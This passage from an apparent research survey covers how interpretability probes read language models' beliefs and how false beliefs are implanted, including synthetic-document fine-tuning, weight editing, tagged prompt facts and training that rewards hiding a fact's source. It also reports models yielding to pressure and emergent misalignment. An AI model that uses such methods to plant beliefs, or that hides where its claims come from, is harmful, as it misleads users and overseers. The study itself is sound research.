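where $\sigma$ again squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The weights define a *truth direction*, and a new statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and fitting gave $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$. A new statement with activations $(3,1)$ would get $\sigma(4)$, or about 0.98. One with activations $(0.5,2)$ would get $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12.

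In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted their probes to 800 true and 800 false statements. The choice of layer matters because truth may be easy to read at one layer and impossible to read at another. A common solution, described in *LUMOS* (2026), is to train a separate probe at every layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on questions reserved for choosing the layer.

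A truth probe does not by itself distinguish a revisable claim from a background assumption. "Governments signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992" and "The current year is 2024" might both score 0.95. The training labels recorded only whether each statement was true, so the score does not measure how the model would respond to contrary evidence or whether its other answers rely on the claim. The tester also has to give the model the statement as text, which makes an unstated assumption explicit.

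### Labels for a revisability probe

A probe for revisability would need labels from evidence tests. A tester could take 2,000 claims, record the model's activations and confidence for each, supply evidence of known strength and measure the shift in confidence. The label would be the actual shift in log-odds divided by the shift given by Bayes' rule. If Bayes' rule gave a shift of ten decibans and the model's confidence shifted by eight, the label would be 0.8. The probe would have to predict this label from the activations recorded before the evidence.

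A probe trained to predict how much a model will revise a claim could score well by detecting something else. For example, if the model updates less on famous facts, the probe might only detect fame. The tester should therefore compare claims that are equally well known and start at the same confidence, test on subjects left out of training, and check that a classifier that sees only the text does worse. Even a good probe would predict responses only to the kind of evidence used for its labels. Detecting background assumptions would require separate labels that record whether answers that depend on a claim change when the claim does.

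The closest existing studies test how models respond to pressure instead of evidence, and their results are mixed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on activations taken just before a model replied to a challenge could not usefully predict whether it would give up its answer, although the same procedure detected perfectly whether the prompt contained a challenge. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), by contrast, activations at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning accounted for up to 74% of the variation in how strongly it leaned towards a user's wrong suggestion. But the model had already read the suggestion, so the activations may have reflected a lean that had already begun. Probing for revisability is harder because the probe must predict a response to something the model hasn't yet seen.

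### P-StaT

Dies, Maynard and colleagues developed a test called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), which has a probe version and a prompt version. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), they applied it to 21 open models with about 3 to 73 billion parameters, in three domains: city locations, medicine uses and word definitions.

Besides true and false statements, they used two kinds that are neither true nor false of the real world. Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", come from stories that the models probably encountered in training. Synthetic statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", use names that a program generated and the researchers checked against real ones. The test treats some of these statements as true and counts how many real truths the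 model then appears to abandon. If $\mathcal B_0$ is the set of true test statements that the model counts as true at the start, and $\mathcal B_\Theta$ the set it counts as true after the change, the retraction rate is

$$\rho=\frac{|\mathcal B_0\setminus\mathcal B_\Theta|}{|\mathcal B_0|}$$

If a model accepts 400 true statements at the start and later stops accepting 100 of them, the rate is 0.25, regardless of how many other statements it starts to accept.

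In the prompt version, the researchers put 100 of the fictional or synthetic statements before a question about a real one. The model chose between "true", "false" and "neither true nor false", and either of the last two counted as a retraction. For cities, the median retraction rate across models was 0.51 with synthetic statements whose names imitated the spelling of real names, and 0.53 with those whose names imitated fictional ones. It was 0.27 with fictional statements, and 0.17 with only those that are true within their story. For word definitions, the rates were 0.49 and 0.67 with the two kinds of synthetic statements, 0.34 with fictional statements, and 0.29 with only those true within their story. The retracted statements were often obscure, technical or ambiguous, such as one placing Lima in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio).

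In the probe version, the researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabeled the fictional or synthetic statements as true and retrained the probe. Retraction rates were much lower, below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions. Synthetic statements also often caused more retractions than fictional ones here, but the differences were small and sometimes reversed.

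The probe version can't show that the models' internal beliefs are stable while their answers are not, because the model never reads the new assumption. The activations for a test statement are the same before and after the relabelling, and only the classifier changes. Suppose the original probe classifies a statement as true if its first activation is above 1, and the retrained probe classifies it as true if its two activations add up to more than 0. A true statement at $(2,-3)$ passes the original rule and fails the new one. Dies and colleagues would count this as a retraction, although nothing in the model has changed.

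The probe version therefore tests how statements are arranged in activation space. A low rate means that a probe can classify the made-up statements as true without misclassifying the real truths. This may not be very difficult, since the probe has thousands of activations to weight, and it does not show whether contrary evidence would change the model's credence.

The prompt version changes what the model reads, but a list of invented cities is not evidence against the location of a real one. Part of the effect may come from having any text before the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which six models that were given a passage disregarded what they had learned in training more than 60% of the time, whether or not the passage was relevant. When Dies and colleagues used a list of true statements as their baseline, the ranking of the conditions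 hardly changed, so the difference between synthetic and fictional statements is probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Whether representations change during a conversation

A more direct test is to keep the probe fixed and change the conversation. A changed answer alone can't show what happened inside the model. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) points out that identifying an internal representation of a fact takes separate evidence.

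Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gathered such evidence from Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before squeezing, they summarised a set of questions by the margin

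$$\sum_i\bigl[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\bigr]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ the incorrect one. If a correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, that question adds 3. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1.5, it adds −2.5.

In a warm-up experiment, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The probe's margin became negative even for basic science questions. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which in ordinary conversations is usually the correct one. For the main experiments, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, with the correct answers still labelled as correct, so that the probe had to learn a direction that worked in both settings.

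The improved probe still flipped on some topics. Its margin became negative for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) after a conversation in which an AI claimed to be conscious, and for questions about chakras (supposed centres of spiritual energy) after one in which an AI praised their power and finally called itself a god. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions. The margin for the general questions stayed roughly the same, so the conversation hadn't reversed the direction for everything.

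Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-play. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories the model had openly written as fiction had much less effect. Role-play seems the most plausible explanation, though the representations would also switch if the model's credence depended on the latest message. Either way, the probe can't show whether a model that has given in is only playing along, because playing a role may move the truth direction as well as the answer.

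Sturgeon and colleagues found much less internal change when models played historical figures. They prompted or trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as people such as Charles Darwin, then tested claims that are false but that the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They put the probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Prompting made the model adopt the character in every identity test but barely moved its representation of truth. The table compares three kinds of further training:

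| Training | Rise in probe score | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a broad worsening of a model's behavior that can follow training on narrow harmful material, in this case bad medical advice. The emergent misalignment row concerns different falsehoods, and its probe figure covers only those that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

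Probe scores only roughly match behaviour. Models with deeper character training defended false claims about as much as emergently misaligned models did, but their probe scores rose less than half as much. Among the models trained on in-character answers, the correlation between a statement's probe score and whether the model defended it was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The challenge ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") also put pressure on the model, so even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the probe measures responsiveness to evidence.

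Whether a model's representations change, or only its output, therefore seems to depend on the situation. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the model had apparently been asserting the claims in its own voice for several turns, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly gave the model a character to play and then a new statement. The two groups also took their readings at different points in the text, although Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statement into the model's own turn.

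### Whether an answer comes from the prompt or from training

In the tax example, it would help to know whether a model took a threshold from the government page in its prompt or from the 2024 tables it learned in training. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to make this distinction in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

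Brink and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a certain name without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to copy it. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and they recorded activations as the model completed it. Earlier work, such as the framework used in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), instead put a false statement in the prompt and checked whether the model repeated it. Brink and colleagues object that this confuses where an answer comes from with how the model resolves a conflict.

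The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, compared with at most about 0.68 for classifiers given only the text. Familiar names always appeared with recalled answers and unfamiliar names with copied ones, so the probe might only have detected whether a name was familiar to the model. To check this, the researchers used questions that the model could answer from either its training or the prompt, and the probe classified 87.1% of those answers as coming from the prompt. When they paired known facts with irrelevant passages, it classified 92% of the answers as coming from training, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. Its score dropped to about 0.72 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer.

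Knowing the source of an answer doesn't show whether the model would revise it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that four of five models followed a passage contradicting their answer from training 97 to 100% of the time when they had been unsure of that answer, and 94 to 99% of the time when they had been sure. A probe might therefore correctly trace an answer to training even if the model would change it after reading one contradicting sentence in the prompt.

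In the treaty example, "32 years" depends on both a signing date and the current year. If the user supplies the date and the model supplies the year, a single label of "prompt" or "training" will be wrong about one of them. Brink and colleagues also excluded numbers and dates from the names they tested, so their results may not extend to this kind of answer.

### Whether changing a representation changes behaviour

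A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to read the truth of negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy". The probes succeeded almost perfectly in every model tested, but several models gave answers that didn't reflect this information until they were trained as assistants.

To test whether a model relies on a claim, researchers can alter its activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their study of abstention. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, moved its activations along the supposed truth direction and measured the change in the probability of answering "True". This is useful evidence, but only about a direct question of truth. If the model relies on the claim, altering the activations should also change its answers to questions that don't mention the claim.

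Interventions can also have different effects at different points in a conversation, so success in one context doesn't guarantee success in another. Lampinen and colleagues found that moving Gemma's activations along one direction made it more likely to answer "Yes" at the start of a conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

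Even a consistent effect needs careful interpretation. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) notes that an altered state might contain the answer or only guide later layers towards it. Changing one representation also may not affect every use of the same information. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited weights to shift the year implied by a model's verb tenses, the year the model stated hardly changed.

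A convincing intervention on the model that assumes the year is 2024 would shift whatever represents the year towards 2026. This should change the model's answers that depend on the year, but not the signing date it gives. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction should not have this effect.

### Assumptions that nobody has put into words

A truth probe scores statements, but the question "How long ago did governments sign the Maastricht Treaty?" contains no statement about the current year. The *contrast method* instead compares three versions of the task. One stipulates that the year is 2024, another that it is 2026, and the third leaves the year unstated. The tester records activations at the same point in each version, such as the end of the question, and checks which stipulated year's activations are closer to those from the third version.

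A simple measure uses averages over many tasks. If $h_T$ is the average activation with the assumption stipulated true (2024), $h_F$ with it stipulated false (2026) and $h_U$ with it unstated, the position of the unstated version is

$$t=\frac{(h_U-h_F)\cdot(h_T-h_F)}{\lVert h_T-h_F\rVert^2}$$

$t$ is 1 when the unstated version matches the 2024 version along the line between the two stipulated versions, and 0 when it matches the 2026 version. With $h_F=(1,1)$, $h_T=(5,1)$ and $h_U=(4,3)$, $t$ is 12/16, or 0.75, which suggests that the model assumes 2024. But $h_U$ lies 2 units away from the line, half the distance between the two stipulated versions, so the model may be in a third state that resembles neither. The tester should therefore report this distance along with $t$.

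*THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a related design to study how models defer to users. Each question appears with the user's opinion either stated or neutralised, and with an answer that either agrees with the opinion or opposes it. Comparing the matched versions isolates the effect of stating the opinion. The year is harder to study this way, because the most interesting version is the one that doesn't mention it.

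The stipulated versions contain "2024" or "2026", so the contrast may pick up the digits instead of an assumption about the present. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports perfect detection of challenges, which shows how easily a classifier can learn what is in a prompt. The tester can fit the contrast on versions with digits and check it on versions that describe the year, such as "the year of the Paris Olympics". The unstated version should also contain an extra sentence of similar length, such as "It is a Tuesday", because adding any sentence can change the activations.

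The contrast might also detect the answer instead of the assumption. By the end of the question, the model may already have begun to compute 32 or 34, which could be enough to make the activations differ. One control is a question with the same answer in both years, such as whether governments signed the treaty more than twenty years ago. If the contrast still separates the stipulated versions, it is detecting more than the answer. A failure to separate them would be ambiguous, because a model may not represent the exact year when the task doesn't require it.

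As in a pressure test, the model may also be pretending that the stipulated year is correct. A version that explicitly asks the model to imagine that the year is 2026 would help show how much of the contrast comes from this pretense.

Even with all these controls, the method may add little to a comparison of answers. If a model answers 32 when told it is 2024, 34 when told it is 2026, and 32 when told nothing, its answers already show which year it assumes. Activations would be more useful when both years lead to the same answer, or when a tester wants to catch an agent's assumption before the agent acts. They could also help show whether a model that still answers 32 after reading an article dated June 2026 has taken in the date. If it has, $t$ should fall towards 0.

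As with the behavioural tests, the tester still has to think of the year in order to stipulate it.

### When a representation counts as a belief

A direction that tracks a claim isn't enough to show that the model believes it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for belief, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

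*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Truth probes usually meet this requirement on their own test sets, but a probe that tracks a different property, such as being both true and easy to verify online, can meet it too. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to the test set for a truth probe, and its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

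*Coherence* requires that the representation be logically consistent and stay consistent when statements are rephrased. If a probe gives a high score to "Paris is in France", it should give a low one to "Paris is not in France", and it should also work on combinations of statements. Laubrock's results suggest that probes can now handle simple negation well, though that is only a small part of coherence.

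*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein specify that a direction whose sign depends on the subject doesn't meet this standard. The truth direction in Gemma looks fairly uniform at the start of a conversation. It fails after the conversation about chakras because it still works for general science but is reversed for claims about chakras.

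*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain. If an intervention makes it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else. The probe version of P-StaT doesn't test use, and the steering results show that use can vary with context.

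The assumption that the year is 2024 is an awkward case for the accuracy requirement because it is false in 2026. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest establishing a method on true beliefs before using it to find systematic errors. A tester could check that a method for reading the year works when the prompt supplies the date before applying it to prompts that don't. Coherence requires that a model that represents the year as 2024 also represent 2025 as the future. Uniformity requires that the same method work on prompts about treaties, taxes and warranties. Use requires that changing the represented year change the answers that depend on it.

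A representation could meet all four criteria and still not show whether the belief is revisable. The criteria apply to a model at a single time, and Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how its beliefs should change during a conversation. To measure revisability, a tester would need to read the represented year before and after the model sees the article from June 2026, and again after a user insists, without evidence, that it is still 2024. If the assumption is revisable and the model changes it only in response to evidence, the reading should move to 2026 after the article and stay there when the user objects.

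## Implanted beliefs as a test case

Nobody knows exactly which training texts lead a model to assume that the year is 2024, so it is hard to check whether a probe or a set of questions has measured that assumption correctly. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by implanting a belief. They choose a false claim that the model doesn't accept, implant it by a known method, and keep a copy of the original model for comparison. If the altered model relies on the claim and the original doesn't, the difference comes from what the researchers added.

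Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Believe It or Not* to study *belief depth*, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it (generality), whether it keeps the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

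### Three ways of implanting a fact

The researchers used 24 false facts in four classes:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the end of the training data | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| After the end of the training data | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

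For each fact, they started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. The description included supporting evidence and likely consequences. They then tried to implant the fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- *Prompting.* Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model of the fact, and the researchers used the most effective set.
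- *Direct editing of weights.* A method called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for the best temperature for baking a cake. It handles only short statements, so the researchers split each description into many separate claims.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning.* A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

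### Which beliefs held up

The researchers tested generality with tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake temperature, they asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Direct editing mostly failed, while prompted and fine-tuned models usually relied on the false fact, though less so when it was egregious.

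When challenged, prompted models often stopped affirming the false fact, but fine-tuned models usually continued to affirm it unless it was egregious. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, Claude argued against the fact for four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to six facts implanted in Qwen3 32B. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

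The researchers also tested whether the models were only pretending by inventing situations in which a wrong answer would cause harm. A model told to pretend the fact was true was much less likely to keep asserting it in these situations. Fine-tuned models were more likely to keep asserting subtle facts and false versions of events from before the training cutoff, which suggests that they weren't just pretending.

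A standard truth probe didn't predict which beliefs the model would keep when challenged. After either prompting or fine-tuning, it classified the false version of most facts as true and the true version as false. A tester using only the probe and the indirect tasks would therefore have rated the two methods about equally. Because the researchers knew how they had implanted each fact, they could see that a model can abandon a claim when questioned, even if the claim influences its other answers and gets a high probe score.

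In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted truths to stop the probes from simply detecting synthetic documents. The probes still caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

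The model may still have believed the facts that the probe caught. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected that the documents presented the fact as unexpected.

Fine-tuning implanted a fact more successfully when the original model gave the false option a higher probability in a multiple-choice question. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. The model's own rating of how plausible the fact was, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. A confidence score may therefore contain some information about how easily training can revise a claim. The result is tentative because it rests on only 24 facts, and it doesn't show how easily evidence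 in a prompt would revise the same claim.

In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues gave fine-tuned models a simulated web search result containing a full account of the true facts, and belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. Pointing out contradictions with other known facts had reduced belief much less, since the models often answered with vague remarks about the need for a nuanced understanding. When the search returned the false account instead, the original model shifted about as far towards the false claim, despite having learned the truth in training. The implanted beliefs were thus about as open to detailed search results as ordinary knowledge was, and these models seem to accept such results in general. For that reason, the shift in the implanted beliefs isn't a sign of good judgement about evidence, although resisting argument and yielding to evidence looks like what we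 would expect of a well-held revisable claim.

### The inverse-cube law of gravity

In Newton's law, the force between two masses is $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The implanted version replaces $r^2$ with $r^3$, so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth. After fine-tuning, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. In some of the indirect tasks, false beliefs about gravity also affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the implanted law, it identified the law as false.

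One explanation is that the cube law is an assumption the model uses without checking until it is asked for criticism. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have added the cube law without removing the square law, leaving the model with two conflicting beliefs. Or the model may have no settled view of gravity and give whichever answer seems to fit the prompt.

The wording of the request makes the last explanation hard to dismiss. In the published examples of this test, the researchers tell the model that a different language model "with some false beliefs" wrote the text, and ask what precisely is false. The request presupposes an error, and a model looking for one might pick the least familiar claim. A good control would make the same request about a text that states the true law. If the model objects that the exponent should be 3, the implanted law also affects its criticism. If it objects to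 whichever law it sees, it is probably just following the request to find a fault.

To see whether criticism changes what the model relies on, a tester could ask about planetary orbits before and after it. For a planet in a circular orbit around a star of mass $M$, the cube law gives

$$\frac{mv^2}{r}=\frac{GMm}{r^3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{2\pi r}{v}=\frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{GM}}$$

so the length of its year grows with $r^2$. Under Newton's law, it grows with $r^{3/2}$. A planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take 16 years to orbit under the cube law and 8 under Newton's. At nine times the distance, the figures are 81 and 27.

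If the model answers 16 to the first question, criticises the text and then answers 27 to the second, it has dropped the cube law after examining it, as we would expect of an untested assumption. If it answers 81 to the second question instead, it has called the law false but kept using it, so it rejected the law only while criticising the text. If it answers 8 to the first question, it may have recalled how orbital periods vary with distance instead of working from the force law.

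The existing evidence best supports the account that the model stores both laws and the prompt determines which it uses. If fine-tuning had erased the original knowledge, the model could hardly identify the cube law as false. Across the facts tested, models were also sometimes better at finding a falsehood when the researchers attributed the text to another model than when they attributed text with the same claims to the model itself. On this account, the second and third explanations describe the same situation. The cube law is still a background assumption in any problem where the model uses it without checking. But the model doesn't have a single credence in the law, so its confidence score on a physics problem would be a poor predictor of whether it will identify the law as false when criticising a text.

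The law's centrality may explain why the implanted belief is so brittle. The cube law conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, tides and spacecraft. It would also make circular orbits unstable, so a model that believed it consistently would need to explain why the Earth hasn't spiralled into the Sun or drifted away. Believing that a golfer turned down a contract in 2022 requires very few changes to other beliefs. Fine-tuning on 40,000 documents can change a model's answers about the law while leaving much of the surrounding knowledge in place. But the egregious facts also contradict more of the original training text, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of centrality.

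### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new round of training for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its instructions. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested the model on new facts. In one test, they put in the tag the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

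They counted a response as belief if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the instructions, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. With 40 training facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 28% to 32%, so a variety of facts seems more useful than extra documents about each one. On questions about causal consequences and numerical estimates, the model came close to models fine-tuned on a single fact, except for events after the end of its training data.

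The measure counts responses that use the fact without naming its source. In the experiment with 40 facts, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, and in 8% it did so without mentioning the source. After training on 500 documents per fact, the figures were 57% and 32%, so the model also became more likely to leave out the source when it used the fact. Belief doesn't require leaving out the source, because somebody can believe a tax threshold and still say they read it on a government website.

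A further round of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. The model then mentioned the tag less often, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have learned to do this without believing the fact any more strongly. To avoid relying on the model's wording, they translated its activations into vocabulary and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false fact than when there was no fact. In the trained models, false and true facts gave similar results on this measure.

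That is some evidence against silent disbelief, though not against role-play. A model playing a character who accepts the fact might not represent it as false, since role-play can reverse a truth probe's readings as well as the model's answers, as it did in the conversations about chakras.

The tagged beliefs were also weaker under challenge. A user first asked the model to reconsider, then claimed to have checked authoritative references that stated the opposite. The researchers counted a belief as surviving only if the model asserted it at the start and after both challenges. Suppose a model asserts the fact at the start of 120 out of 200 conversations and still asserts it after both challenges in 90. Its score is 45%, although it kept the belief in 75% of the conversations where it had expressed it. A low score can therefore mean that the model never accepted the fact, not that it gave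 way when challenged.

Here the model mainly learned to treat the contents of the tag as true. This is more like Schroeder's standards for weighing evidence than like a claim about Canada or anything else. The training documents never had to state the rule, because the model could infer it from thousands of examples that agreed with their tags. A tester who asked only about individual facts could easily miss this habit.

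### Beliefs behind first-person reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether a model can pick up a belief from text that almost never states it. They used a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy in which people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react to, cope with, remember and explain events. The six beliefs they tested were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each.

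For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The situations and questions were the same for every belief, and words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They then tested the models on a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, and counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

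The main analysis covered only kinds of question absent from training, such as how the speaker copes with an event or explains it. Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief one time in six on average. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this increase. In one model, the researchers compared training on the half of the reactions that revealed the belief most clearly with training on the other half. The less revealing half had a smaller effect overall, but about the same share of it carried over to untrained kinds of question.

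The training also changed how willing models were to answer factual questions. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. Without that option, the two versions got nearly the same number right. It would therefore be a mistake to treat these models' abstentions as a sign of low confidence in the answer, because the difference came from training about the speaker's ability, which left their factual knowledge largely unchanged.

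It is less certain that the models acquired a *belief*. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score in a neutral context, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So much of the questionnaire result could reflect a general preference for certain replies. The same preference might make "I don't know" more likely, since it sounds like something an "incapable" speaker would say. Renaming the option "skip this question" would be a simple way to test this. Wu and colleagues also didn't test how the models respond to contrary evidence, so their results don't show whether the beliefs are revisable.

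### Learning an assumption that no text states

Models may acquire ordinary background assumptions in a similar way. A news article from 2024 might describe the Paris Olympics as this summer's games and give people's ages as of that year. A model trained on many such articles could learn to treat 2024 as the present, even if none of them explicitly states it.

Training can also make a model believe a claim without giving it good reason to. In an experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every synthetic document carried a warning that it was false and had been inserted to mislead a language model. The model still learned the claims, except the egregious ones, about as well as it did without the warnings. When asked directly, models could easily tell from the warnings that the documents were false, but they apparently didn't use this ability during training. A claim learned this way would be a background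 assumption from the start.

The role in which a model produces a text seems to matter more than such warnings. When the researchers trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the fact was true, it didn't believe the fact once they removed the instructions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 22.0 points when the reactions were its own replies, by 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and by 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. So presenting the text as somebody else's words weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

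None of these studies implanted a particular fact using only documents that presuppose it. Sutradhar and Roger used some documents that only assume a fact as background, but also others that state the same fact outright. Slocum and colleagues found that clearer, more direct reinforcement implanted beliefs more strongly, which suggests that documents that only presuppose a fact would have less effect.

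A direct test could use the false claim that Sweden signed the Maastricht Treaty. One copy of a model would read documents that state the claim, and another would read the same number of documents that only mention where the Swedish minister sat or which pen he used. Both copies would then answer the direct and loaded questions about Sweden's signature. If the second copy named a minister but still denied that Sweden had signed, it would have learned to rely on the claim without accepting it.

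### How implanted facts differ from ordinary ones

A model normally learns a fact from texts scattered throughout its training, some of which may contradict it, but it learns an implanted fact from thousands of consistent documents during a short period at the end. Fine-tuned models also tend to bring up the implanted fact too often. For example, a model that had learned false trial results for a drug called Relyvrio mentioned the drug when a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Adding web pages to the fine-tuning data and a special marker before each document made such mentions less frequent but didn't eliminate them. By contrast, models seldom mention their ordinary background assumptions, which makes those assumptions difficult to find.

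Belief depth also depends partly on how varied the training documents are. When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it used the fact much less in indirect tasks. The generality of an ordinary belief could also depend on the variety of the documents the model learned it from.

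Resistance to challenge is especially hard to interpret because the documents contain arguments for the implanted claim. In a published debate about Kansas, the opposing model objected that a 52–48 victory was too narrow to trigger an immediate abortion ban. The fine-tuned model replied with details from its documents about rural turnout and campaign messages. The objection was weak, since a narrow majority still wins, and the opposing model never mentioned the actual result, in which 59% voted against the amendment. Keeping the claim was a fairly reasonable response to that challenge.

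Researchers could test whether a model keeps an implanted claim because of learned arguments or a more basic unwillingness to give it up. They could train one copy of the model on documents that argue for the claim and another on the same number of documents that merely assert it, then challenge both with the same objections, including some that none of the documents answer. If only the first copy kept the claim, and only against objections its documents answer, its resistance would come from the arguments it had learned, whereas a hinge should survive in the second copy too.

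## How humans and text-trained models differ

Researchers usually implant a belief in a model by training it on documents, whereas people acquire some of their firmest beliefs before they can read or talk. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the box than when it stopped at the box. Without being told, they apparently expected one solid object to block another.

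### What text leaves out

A model trained only on text learns about the world from what people write down, and people seldom write down the obvious. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named the resulting mismatch between text and the world *reporting bias*. The web text they counted mentioned people murdering more often than people breathing. A model that assumed events happen as often as they are mentioned would be wrong about the things people take for granted.

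Early tests supported this worry. In 2021, Cory Paik and colleagues compared the colours that language models and people associated with 521 everyday objects. The models' answers were closer to the distorted frequencies in text than to people's answers, and models that had also learned from images did better. A year later, Chenyu Zhang and colleagues also found that images helped with visible properties, but that making the models larger didn't. All these models were far smaller than those of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

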